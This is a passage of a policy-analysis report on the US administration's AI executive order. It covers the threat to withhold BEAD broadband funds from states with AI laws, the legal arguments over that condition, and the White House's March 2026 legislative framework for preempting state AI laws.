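In November 2026, California and NTIA were in a dispute that is easy to confuse with the AI order's funding threat. It concerned Condition 50, a clause in the terms of BEAD construction grants that NTIA added in November 2025, before Trump signed the order.

Under Condition 50, a state that accepts its grant may not enforce its own broadband rules against internet providers that receive BEAD money. The ban lasts 14 years and covers existing and future laws, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California would have to stop enforcing its net neutrality law, which requires providers to treat all websites and apps equally, and its rules on affordable plans.

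California accepted the $1.4 billion in early November but challenged the conditions (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state also wanted to keep its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area who asks. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state's objections had not persuaded NTIA.

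Dayen, Johnson and Neenan all describe this as a dispute about internet service rules. It shows that the administration was willing to use construction money to change state laws, but it is not evidence that NTIA has enforced the AI order. Trump's AI order targeted only the leftover funds.

### Whether the threat changed state laws

When Trump signed the order, Blair Levin, a policy analyst at New Street Research, thought states might choose not to fight to get the money sooner. Levin also expected both Republican and Democratic states to press the government to define "onerous", Fierce Network reported.

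Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, had proposed spending the money on AI infrastructure and on training workers to use AI. In spring 2026, state legislators withdrew bipartisan AI bills. Several had heard that administration officials opposed the bills and were threatening to withhold BEAD funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

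One of the bills, Senate Bill 246, would have regulated how insurance companies use AI. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Jay Luneau, dropped it after learning that it put the broadband money at risk. "We stand to lose a lot of money," Luneau said.

Luneau gave the threat as the reason for abandoning the bill, which is good evidence that it worked, even though Commerce had not published a list and NTIA had not issued a notice. The missing list may have made the threat more effective, because supporters of the bill could not point to an official definition to argue that a law about insurers was safe.

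The evidence from Missouri is weaker. In April, some lawmakers there hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing the state's $900 million, Broadband Breakfast reported, citing the Missouri Independent. Their hesitation doesn't show that the threat stopped the bill.

Elsewhere, states continued to pass AI laws. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in June reported that lawmakers were working on bills about chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, and preventing AI catastrophes. Many had switched to narrower bills, which the story links to governors vetoing or otherwise blocking broader ones, not to broadband money.

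Louisiana and Missouri may have been more cautious because they had more to lose. Their Republican leaders also had more reason than California's Democrats to avoid a fight with Trump. Colorado's leaders had criticized the state's AI act well before the order, so the act's replacement is not clear evidence that the broadband threat worked.

Withdrawing a bill did not get a state its money any sooner. Six months after Louisiana's legislators withdrew their bill, the state was still waiting for NTIA to say how it could spend its non-deployment funds, and Cassidy was among the senators asking the agency for an answer.

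## Can the government lawfully withhold the funds?

The government probably can't lawfully withhold the funds. The law that created BEAD lets NTIA judge how a state plans to spend its money, and it doesn't mention AI. But the same law makes NTIA's decisions very hard to challenge, so a state could have the better argument and still lose. No state appears to have sued over the AI condition by early December 2026, and no court had ruled on it.

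The case against the condition has four premises:

1. Congress set each state's share of BEAD by formula.
2. NTIA can refuse a state's spending plan only for reasons in the statute.
3. A state's AI laws are not one of those reasons.
4. The president cannot add a condition that Congress did not authorize.

The administration's best chance is to dispute the third premise by arguing that the statute's broad language covers AI laws.

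### What NTIA can refuse

Section 1702 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, *Grants for broadband deployment*, contains the formula for dividing the funds among the states. Each state got at least $100 million, and most of the remaining money was divided by each state's share of the country's unserved locations, meaning homes and businesses without basic broadband. A state with 3% of those locations got 3% of that money, regardless of its laws.

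States still needed NTIA's approval to use their shares. Under subsection (e), NTIA must determine whether "the use of funds proposed" in a state's final plan is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act, and complies with subsection (f). That subsection lists six uses:

- building networks where service is missing or slow
- connecting community institutions such as libraries
- data collection, mapping and planning
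- internet and Wi-Fi in apartment buildings
- broadband adoption, including affordable devices
- any other use that the head of NTIA finds necessary for the program's goals

NTIA has the most discretion over the last item. If Colorado wanted to spend its leftover money on laptops for poor households and on telehealth, NTIA could not call the laptops a forbidden use, because Congress listed affordable devices. Telehealth is not on the list, so Colorado would need NTIA to find it necessary.

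NTIA could try to use this discretion to enforce the order by finding telehealth necessary only in states without onerous AI laws. This may be its most defensible option. But it would have to explain why patients in a state that regulates hiring software need telehealth less, and it would still have no good reason to refuse the laptops.

The statute also lets NTIA take back awarded money on certain grounds, such as a state spending it wastefully or distributing it unfairly. Those grounds do not include passing a law the administration dislikes.

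Some members of Congress think NTIA already owes states the leftover money. In a June 2026 letter, Representative McClain Delaney's office argued that the statute provides for a single final proposal covering both construction and other uses. The statute's text gives this some support, because once NTIA approves a final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of the state's allocation. NTIA has now approved every final proposal. It could answer that the plans it approved covered only construction, so it has not yet approved any use for the remaining money.

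### Whether "public interest" covers AI laws

The order cites subsections (e) and (f) as the basis for the broadband condition. *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of that claim. McGrail, a former Commerce Department adviser, now works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group.

McGrail expects the administration to argue that AI applications increase demand for fast networks, so state laws that burden AI make federally funded networks less valuable. Giving more money to a state with such laws would then be against the public interest and the purposes of BEAD. Congress didn't define "public interest", which leaves room for this argument.

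However, the statutory test is whether the proposed *use of funds* is in the public interest, and a laptop program helps the same households whether or not their state regulates AI in hiring. The "purposes of this Act" are also narrower than the phrase suggests, because the official notes to the code define "this Act" as the broadband division of the 2021 infrastructure law.

McGrail adds that the administration's reading has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency also depends on internet connections, so under that reading NTIA could also refuse money to states that regulate it.

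The reading would also let NTIA override the formula. If a state does not use its full share by the deadline, the statute requires NTIA to divide the unused money among other states by the same formula. Congress therefore planned for unspent money without giving NTIA a general power to decide which states deserved funding.

Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, was more cautious about the states' chances. He said in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) that the law gives the head of NTIA a lot of leeway in running the program, and that a challenge on those grounds could be difficult. That leeway certainly covers decisions about technology or costs, but it is less clear that it extends to judging state laws on unrelated subjects.

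If a court found the statute ambiguous, the states could invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2023 to strike down Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. The administration could reply that $21 billion is far less and courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations. But the condition is meant to influence AI regulation across the country, and McGrail thinks a court would probably want clearer language than "public interest."

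### Whether state AI laws harm broadband

Trump told NTIA to describe the harm from "fragmented" state AI rules. Conway thought this was an attempt to tie the condition to the program's goal of expanding broadband. The administration needs that connection to show that the condition serves the statute's purposes and to satisfy a constitutional test.

The argument holds only if state AI laws reduce the number or quality of AI applications, people become less willing to pay for fast internet as a result, and providers then lose enough revenue to endanger their networks.

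Each step is doubtful for the laws the administration has criticized. If Colorado's rules led a company to withdraw its résumé-screening software from the state, rural families would still want broadband for school, work and video calls. Bullock found it hard to imagine a realistic case in which transparency rules for AI companies would significantly affect broadband construction.

The statute also requires providers to build, and generally to start serving customers within four years of receiving a grant. A provider therefore can't abandon a project just because fewer people use chatbots than it had hoped.

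The penalty is also a poor match for the argument behind it. The order leaves construction money alone and withholds money that states could spend on devices and digital skills, which would give more people a reason to subscribe. If AI laws endangered construction, one would expect the condition to apply to construction money. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society saw another contradiction in the administration cutting fiber projects from BEAD while saying it wanted the program to promote AI.

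Some AI laws could pass this test. If a state law made internet providers wait a year for permission to use AI to detect network faults, it might raise the cost of running a BEAD-funded network. NTIA could defend a condition limited to such laws much more easily than one covering every onerous AI law.

### Notice, relatedness and coercion

The Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to grants, even to get states to do things it could not order them to do. The Supreme Court has limited this power in several ways.

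**Clear notice.** Congress must state the conditions on federal money "unambiguously", so that states know what they are agreeing to. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), which concerned a law that funded state services for people with developmental disabilities and also listed those people's rights. The Court refused to make states guarantee the rights because Congress had not clearly made them a condition of the money.

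When NTIA announced the BEAD allocations in 2023, the statute contained no warning that an AI law could cost a state part of its share. The administration could reply that NTIA's notice would explain the condition before any state accepted the leftover money. But McGrail argues that the condition must be in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes NTIA to make. On that view, the administration's reply depends on whether subsections (e) and (f) cover AI laws.

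**Relation to the program.** In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The condition was related to the grants' purpose because young people were driving across state lines to drink, which made the roads more dangerous. The link between AI laws and broadband is much weaker. Still, courts have rarely struck down a condition for being too weakly linked to the program, and McGrail expects a judge who accepts the administration's reading of the statute to accept the link too.

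**Coercion.** Under the Affordable Care Act, states that refused to expand Medicaid could lose all their Medicaid funding. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that this was coercion because the loss could exceed 10% of a state's budget. The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget.

The broadband threat falls between the two. McGrail calculates that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, could face a one-time loss of about $570 million, or 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget. Bullock considers the coercion argument at least somewhat plausible, but McGrail expects it to fail. McGrail is probably right, because the loss threatened in *NFIB* was much larger. Matsui's charge of "illegal federal coercion" is therefore one of the weaker constitutional objections to the order.

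### Whether only Congress can attach the condition

Congress wrote the conditions in *Dole* and *NFIB*, but Trump wrote this one. That raises the separate objection that the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to decide how to spend federal money.

Blair Levin of New Street Research thought this argument gave states a "material chance" of winning. The states would have to convince a judge that the White House was doing by executive action what Congress should do by legislation. A bipartisan group of legislators from 28 states had made a related complaint before Trump signed the order, warning that withholding the money would defy Congress's mandate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds* (2025).

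The objection depends heavily on whether the statute gives NTIA discretion to consider state AI laws. If it does, the president can tell NTIA how to use that discretion; otherwise, he has no power of his own to add the condition.

The failed moratorium helps the states. Cruz's text would have given NTIA the power to take back BEAD money over state AI laws. He would have had less need to add that power if NTIA already had it, and the Senate removed the text. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Congress rejects proposals for many reasons and courts are wary of drawing conclusions from failed bills.

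### "To the maximum extent allowed by Federal law"

The order requires NTIA to exclude states only as far as federal law allows. If NTIA's lawyers decided that the statute allows no such exclusion, the agency could issue a notice that excluded no states and still comply with the order.

Courts have disagreed about how much protection such phrases give. In 2017, Trump ordered officials, "to the extent consistent with law", to deny grants to "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 2018 that the order still violated the separation of powers, because its clear purpose was to withhold money without permission from Congress. But in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order by President George W. Bush on labor agreements in federally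 funded construction. The court relied partly on similar wording, and reasoned that it should not block the whole order just because some agency might make an unlawful decision.

The 2002 ruling matters more for BEAD because the statute sends challenges to NTIA's decisions to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which must follow that ruling. The phrase therefore protects the order itself well. It would do little to protect a notice denying Colorado its money, because NTIA would then have to defend its own view of what the law allows.

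### When a state could sue

To sue, a state generally has to show that it has suffered harm or is about to. States have had no clear decision to challenge because there has been no list of onerous laws and no AI notice from NTIA. McGrail wrote in January 2026 that state attorneys general were preparing to challenge the order. Their best opportunity would come if NTIA published a notice excluding their states or rejected a state's spending plan because of its AI law.

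Even then, the U.S. Code would make the case difficult. Subsection (n) requires the court to uphold NTIA's decision unless it involved corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct, and does not list misreading the statute as an exception. Subsection (o) exempts BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that states normally use to challenge federal agencies. A state therefore probably could not argue that the notice was "arbitrary and capricious", and it could not use that act to make NTIA issue its overdue guidance.

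States have two possible ways around these limits. They could argue that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not one made "under this section", so subsection (n) doesn't apply. McGrail notes that in *NRC v. Texas* the Supreme Court recently described this kind of claim as narrow. States could also bring constitutional claims, which courts are reluctant to assume Congress meant to block.

The second route also has a problem under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that officials do not automatically violate the Constitution when they exceed their powers under a statute. The administration would argue that the states were presenting a dispute about the BEAD statute as a constitutional case. The states could answer that the notice requirement in *Pennhurst* comes from the Constitution itself.

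A state might also decide that suing isn't worth it. Conway said states have usually been willing to accept conditions they dislike but can tolerate, and a lawsuit could delay the money for years. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the moratorium debate that small conservative states need BEAD money while California and New York can afford to go without it. If so, the states under the most pressure may be the least likely to sue.

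### Rulings on other grant conditions

States have done well in several similar cases. In the closest one, the Department of Transportation required states to help enforce immigration law to receive its grants. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions. The first and third grounds would apply well to the AI condition, but the second came from the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't cover BEAD. Bullock cautioned that higher courts might not uphold the ruling.

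States also sued the Department of Housing and Urban Development over changes to its Continuum of Care grants, which pay for homelessness programs. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, a Rhode Island court temporarily blocked the changes in December 2025 and refused to lift the block in February 2026.

A federal judge also ruled on the Digital Equity Act, a $2.75 billion program that Congress created in the same infrastructure law as BEAD. *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars* (Tribble, 2026) reports that the judge decided Trump could not end the program on his own, but agreed with the administration that using race as a factor in awarding the grants was unconstitutional. The decision on ending the program supports the view that a president can't cancel spending that Congress has required. But with BEAD, the administration would claim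 to be using discretion that Congress gave NTIA, which is easier to defend than ending a whole program.

In a separate lawsuit over canceled grants, 22 states warned that the administration's legal theory could also endanger BEAD awards, including Wisconsin's $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *22 States Sue Trump Administration Over ‘Unlawful’ Federal Grant Cancellations* describes a dispute about when agencies may terminate grants, not about state AI laws.

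California's dispute over Condition 50, the ban on enforcing certain state broadband rules, could produce a more direct precedent. In its acceptance letter, California told NTIA that the state's net neutrality law voids any waiver of its protections. Community Networks' *California Tells NTIA* reported that the state will sign agreements with the companies receiving the money only if it first settles its disagreements with NTIA.

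Condition 50 is easier to connect to BEAD than the AI condition is. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) defends it as protecting the "financial viability" of the projects, and a state limit on internet prices could reduce what a provider earns from a new network. If a court found Condition 50 unlawful, the AI condition would be much harder to defend. A win for NTIA would help the administration less, because it would still have to show that AI laws affect broadband.

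Whether the government can lawfully withhold other federal grants under the order will vary by program. Bullock estimates that the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars in grants a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Congress gave agencies so much freedom over some of these grants that they may be able to refuse a state for almost any reason. But most grant programs lack BEAD's unusual protection from lawsuits, so a state that lost a wildfire grant over its AI hiring law might have an easier time in court than one that lost its broadband money.

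## What were Sacks and Kratsios told to write, and what did they deliver?

Through most of the order, Trump tried to pressure states without a new statute, but in Section 8 he told Sacks and Kratsios to propose one that would override state AI laws directly. They published 27 recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. These cover every subject the order named and add several ideas from the Action Plan, but they protect state child safety laws less clearly than the order did.

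### What section 8 required

Section 8 consists of two sentences. In the first, Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to "jointly prepare a legislative recommendation" for a uniform federal policy that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy of minimal burdens. In the second, he listed the kinds of state law that they could not propose to preempt. According to the text in the Federal Register, these were "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on:

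- child safety protections
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms
- state governments' purchase and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

The last item left room for more carve-outs, though Trump did not specify who would decide on them. The list protected only "otherwise lawful" laws, so a child safety law that violated the First Amendment would not qualify.

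A short bill that banned conflicting state laws and repeated these exceptions would have satisfied section 8. But Trump had written in section 1 that the national framework "should also" protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities, though he used the stronger "must" for preemption.

Section 8 of the order set no deadline, and Sacks and Kratsios took 99 days to deliver the framework. Nobody outside the government could have sued them for ignoring the carve-outs, because section 9 creates no enforceable rights.

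A commentary carried by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors into thinking that the child safety carve-out applied to the whole order, not just the proposal to Congress. The accusation relies on private conversations with governors' offices.

### How they drafted it

Sacks had outlined much of the framework before Trump signed the order. According to Webull, he promised in a post on 8 December 2025 that a federal framework would protect "the 4 C's" (child safety, communities, creators and censorship). He added competitiveness as a fifth. The first four were missing from the leaked November draft of the order, so the White House probably settled on them in the three weeks before the signing.

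In the same post, Sacks argued that AI belongs under federal control because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce", according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media group. The framework has a shorter version of the argument, describing AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

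The day after the signing, Sacks said the administration was moving toward a common standard that it would develop with Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Kratsios gave lawmakers little more detail when he testified to a House science subcommittee on 14 January. Its Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte of California, wanted "a federal lane" and "a state lane" for AI regulation, and pressed Kratsios on where the boundary should be. Kratsios pointed to the order's carve-outs and said he and Sacks would work with Congress "over the next weeks and months", according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

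In early March, Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) collected outside experts' predictions about the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right research group, expected a softer version of California's and New York's rules for advanced models. He also thought Congress might give legal authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The framework includes neither. Thierer was closer on preemption, which he expected to be narrower than in the 2025 moratorium. Amy Bos of NetChoice mentioned speculation that a children's safety package might help AI legislation pass Congress, and the framework opens with child safety.

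The White House began opposing new state laws before it released its own proposal. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) listed direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah among the White House's tactics.

Less is known about whom Sacks and Kratsios consulted. They had been working with lawmakers, including the leaders of the House and Senate majorities, for a few weeks before the release, according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*. Blackburn said she had worked on her own bill with the White House for months, and also with child safety advocates, artists and AI companies. News accounts of the drafting do not mention a public call for comments like the one for the Action Plan. They also do not name any Democrats whom Sacks and Kratsios consulted, although Kratsios said the proposal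 could win support from both parties.

### The release, and Sacks's departure

On the evening before the release, Kratsios told Fox News that he wanted Congress to act "this year" and "as fast as we can". Sacks described the framework as a response to the growing number of state rules.

In its announcement, the White House listed six objectives, which match the framework's first six parts. It presented preemption, which was not on the list, as a condition for the rest, arguing that the framework could succeed only if it applied uniformly nationwide. Kratsios was more open about the bargain at an Axios event on 25 March, saying, "We can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it," as quoted in Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’* (2026).

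This helps explain why an administration that usually opposes AI regulation began its proposal with new rules for AI companies. CSET had suggested that the section on children might be an attempt to make the preemption request more acceptable by including popular policies. Kratsios's remark supports that reading, though the administration may also have wanted the child safety rules for their own sake.

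Kratsios had admitted the day before that getting a bipartisan bill through both chambers would be a "big challenge" (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026). Sacks was more upbeat on 26 March, saying that the framework had received "a very good reception from Capitol Hill" and that many Democrats would like a national standard (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like*, 2026).

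Sacks stepped down as Special Advisor that same day, but he already had a post on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. ForkLog's *David Sacks Steps Down as White House ‘Crypto Czar’* quotes him as "continuing my work as co-chair", and a photo caption in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) identifies him as the council's chair in 2025. Trump had named the council's first 13 members a day earlier, nearly all of them current or former heads of large technology companies. The council only gives advice, which left Kratsios as the framework's main advocate inside the White House.

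### Where the seven parts came from

Five of the framework's seven parts come from the order, and the other two come mostly from the Action Plan. The numbers in parentheses show how many recommendations each part contains.

| Part | What Congress should do | Closest earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| I. Children (7) | Require age checks and safety features on AI services that minors are likely to use, and give parents more control | Section 1 of the order; the Take It Down Act of 2025 |
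| II. Communities (5) | Keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, speed up federal permits, fight AI scams, build national security expertise and help small businesses | Section 1 of the order; the Action Plan on permits and security; the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 |
| III. Creators (4) | Leave the dispute over AI training and copyright to the courts, and consider laws on group licensing and AI copies of people | Section 1 of the order |
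| IV. Free speech (2) | Stop federal officials from pressuring AI companies over content, and give people a way to seek redress | Section 1 of the order; the Action Plan on free speech |
| V. Innovation (3) | Create regulatory sandboxes, open up federal data, and avoid creating a new AI regulator | The Action Plan |
| VI. Workforce (3) | Add AI training to existing programs, study how AI changes work, and support land-grant universities | The Action Plan |
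| VII. Preemption (3) | Override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, with carve-outs | Section 8 of the order |

DLA Piper (2026) also found that the framework covers every topic the order named. But Trump had given Sacks and Kratsios only a phrase or two on each of the first four topics, so they had to work out what protecting children or respecting copyrights would involve.

**Children.** The framework suggests that AI services could check ages through "parental attestation", which means having a parent vouch for a child's age. This avoids collecting identity documents or face scans, which privacy experts and the industry oppose, but a teenager could easily pretend to be a parent. Mollenkamp noted in *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* that the administration asked Congress only to affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI. The main federal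 protections cover children under 13, so affirming them would not help teenagers.

**Communities.** The recommendation on electricity bills is newer than the order. Under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Trump promoted at a White House event on 4 March, technology companies promised to supply or buy the extra power their data centers need and pay for the necessary grid upgrades. Congress may find this hard to turn into law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) that state commissions traditionally regulate household electricity rates, so a federal guarantee might require overriding some of their authority.

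**Creators.** The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted work is legal, but asked Congress to let the courts decide. It also suggested letting copyright owners bargain together. If a hundred local newspapers agreed today on a minimum price for the use of their articles in AI training, they might face a price-fixing lawsuit. The proposal would remove that risk. But an AI company could still refuse to pay and argue that it needs no license, so the newspapers' bargaining power would depend on how the courts rule on training.

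**Free speech.** The order accused states of forcing companies to build bias into their models, but part IV of the framework would restrict only the federal government. CSET thought the aim might be to keep a future administration from reversing Trump's policies on AI bias. A company might also use a law based on part IV against Trump's FTC, whose July proposal would treat some secret "equity" goals in AI models as deceptive. The FTC would presumably answer that it was preventing deception and had no ideological agenda. A court would struggle to settle this because, as Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* observed, the framework offers no objective baseline for ideological neutrality.

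### What came from the Action Plan

The order does not mention regulatory sandboxes, access to federal data or worker training. All three appear in the Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in plain text. Sacks and Kratsios moved them into the framework in shorter, vaguer form.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while the government relaxes some of its rules. The plan called for sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" run with the help of agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, and participants were expected to share their data and results openly. For example, a start-up testing software that reads heart scans might have gotten quicker access to hospitals if it published the software's error rate. The framework calls on Congress to establish sandboxes but doesn't name an agency or require participants to share data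 and results. Cruz had already introduced a more specific bill, which would let companies apply to have federal rules waived for up to ten years, with Kratsios's office in charge.

On data, the plan proposed secure computing facilities where researchers could work with restricted federal records, and minimum quality standards for scientific datasets. It also included a commitment to protect privacy and confidentiality. The framework only recommends that Congress pay to make federal datasets available to industry and academia in "AI-ready formats". Those datasets could include sensitive health data as well as weather records, and Congress would have to add the safeguards.

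The plan's proposals for workers were the most ambitious of the three. The plan called for a research hub in the Labor Department to measure AI's effect on jobs, and for the department to spend discretionary funds on retraining people who lost their jobs to AI. The framework keeps the research and calls for more study of "task-level workforce realignment", or which parts of a job AI takes over. It also keeps AI training in apprenticeships and other existing programs, but has no specific recommendation to help people who have already lost their jobs.

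Part VI adds support for land-grant institutions, the public universities that Congress originally funded with grants of federal land. These universities would give technical help, run demonstration projects and develop AI programs for young people. White House officials told Fox News that the framework delivered on the order "while also expanding workforce and education opportunities", which confirms that this part went beyond Trump's instructions.

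Part V adds a request that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The Action Plan had relied on existing agencies but contained no such request. Reason's libertarian reading, *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), contrasted the request with New York's RAISE Act, which created a state office for AI transparency.

### How the carve-outs changed

Part VII follows section 8 in outline, but Sacks and Kratsios reworded every carve-out.

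| Subject | The order's carve-out | The framework's carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| Children | State AI laws on "child safety protections" | Laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children" |
| Data centers | State AI laws on computing and data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms | Zoning laws and state powers over where AI infrastructure goes |
| State governments | State procurement and use of AI | Rules for a state's own use of AI, including in policing and public education |
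| Other topics | To be determined | Laws of general applicability that prevent fraud or protect consumers |

The change to the first carve-out matters most. A law of general applicability, such as a ban on child sexual abuse material, applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI. The framework explicitly protects such bans even when the images are AI-generated. But many newer state laws specifically target AI.

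Suppose a state bans companion chatbots from conducting romantic role-play with anyone under 16. This is plainly a state AI law on child safety, so section 8 barred Sacks and Kratsios from proposing to preempt it. But the law is not generally applicable, because it covers only chatbots. To keep the ban under the framework, the state would have to rely on the phrase "particular laws to protect children". That phrase could mean laws written specially for AI, but it follows the word "including", which suggests that these laws must also be generally applicable. Part I of the White House text supports this narrower reading, since it protects only states' "generally applicable laws protecting children".

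Readers disagreed about how much this protects. The blogger thezvi, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, called the wording in part I "remarkably narrow". Davis Wright Tremaine took it as a sign that the administration thought states should regulate AI to protect children. Senator Hawley was encouraged that the framework carved out "particularly the children's safety laws", which he thought should stay in place "no matter what". His support depended on a broad reading. If Congress adopted the narrow one, states could lose the chatbot laws that Hawley and other Republicans had defended in 2025.

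On the narrow reading, Sacks and Kratsios also went beyond what Trump had allowed them to propose, though perhaps not intentionally. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to protect existing laws that happen to apply to AI without encouraging states to pass new AI laws labeled as child safety measures.

The data center carve-out became narrower too. The order's wording would have protected a state law requiring data centers to report their water use, but the framework's carve-out covers only zoning. The state could still argue that its law is not an AI law. However, Sacks and Kratsios asked Congress to streamline only federal permits, although section 8 would have let them propose general reforms that override state permit rules.

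The carve-out for state governments is about as broad as before, and the carve-out for fraud and consumer protection is new. A state attorney general could therefore still use the fraud law that covers human callers to sue a company that cheated pensioners with an AI-cloned voice.

### Three new limits on states

Part VII keeps a version of the order's general test, under which state laws may not "act contrary to" the national strategy for AI dominance. It also lists three things states should not do.

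The limit on states regulating AI development would probably remove most of the force of California's SB 53, because the safety practices and risk assessments that developers must disclose under that law largely concern how a company builds and tests a model. California could try to keep the law's requirement to report safety incidents by arguing that incidents often happen after development ends. Davis Wright Tremaine expected disputes over what counts as development.

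The White House justifies this limit with Sacks's point about interstate commerce, along with foreign policy and national security. The interstate commerce argument has helped the Justice Department little in court since the Supreme Court's pork ruling, but Congress can use its power over interstate commerce without showing that a state law is unconstitutional. It is harder to say whether Congress should, because the framework would put little in SB 53's place. It recommends only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand advanced models and make plans, in consultation with developers, for any concerns. CSET inferred that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating development and then decline to regulate it federally.

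States could not place an undue burden on using AI for something that "would be lawful if performed without AI". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered how this limit would apply to California's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot. The limit applies because a business may lawfully talk to customers without AI, so the question is whether the disclosure is an undue burden. One line of text at the start of a chat probably isn't. The limit would also apply to a requirement to assess an AI system's impact every time it helps decide on a loan, since a bank may lawfully make that decision without AI, but whether that burden is undue is a closer question.

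The principle behind this limit is attractive for ordinary tasks. If an accountant may prepare a tax return by hand, it is hard to see why a state should make it much more difficult to do the same work with software. But AI can also change an activity by making it easy to do on a large scale. A shopkeeper may lawfully recognize a former customer on the street, while a network of cameras that identifies every passerby raises different concerns. A state that restricted such cameras would have to defend its law as a justified burden, even if nobody had ever needed a law against shopkeepers recognizing their customers.

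Under the framework, states could not punish a developer for a third party's "unlawful conduct" involving its model. This limit would be difficult to apply to laws such as Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" images of people. If a user breaks federal law by making and sharing a fake nude image of a classmate, and Minnesota fines the company that supplied the tool, the company could argue that it was being punished for the user's crime. Minnesota would answer that it was punishing the company's own decision to offer the tool. The state could also invoke the carve-out for laws that protect children, but the framework has no rule for which prevails when a carve-out and a limit both apply.

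Davis Wright Tremaine saw the same conflict with product liability, the state law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Courts can hold manufacturers responsible for misuse they should have foreseen. For example, a carmaker whose brakes failed could not escape a lawsuit just because the driver was illegally speeding. The framework could be read as excusing AI developers from that rule. This largely depends on whether "penalize" means only fines and criminal penalties or also covers compensation paid to victims.

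ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) called the preemption request "unusually assertive". Federal laws often preempt state rules on one narrow subject, such as a reporting format, and the framework's three limits are much broader. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, thought the request "seems modest", but it was comparing the limits with the administration's earlier positions, including its support for the 2025 moratorium.

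### What Sacks and Kratsios left out

The framework does not mention broadband funding or ask Congress to let agencies withhold other grants over state AI laws. If Congress overrode a state law directly, the government would not need to use grants to get the state to stop enforcing it. Still, asking Congress to write the broadband condition into the BEAD statute could have fixed the order's main legal weakness, which was that Congress had not authorized it. It would also have revived the part of Cruz's moratorium that had worried senators from rural states, which may be why Sacks and Kratsios avoided it.

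They also left out any federal disclosure standard for AI models, although the order had directed the FCC to consider one. Companies would gain relief from state disclosure rules without having to follow a national one. According to Thierer, the leading objection to the 2025 moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". The framework proposes real requirements for child safety, but that objection still applies to its treatment of the risks of advanced models.

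The framework also omits CAISI, even though the Action Plan had put it in charge of testing advanced models for national security risks. It doesn't repeat the order's complaint that state laws force models to produce "false results" either. Colorado's law would have to fall under one of the three limits or the general ban on undue burdens.

Unlike the moratorium, the proposed preemption has no end date. It would last until Congress changed it.

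### Supporters and critics

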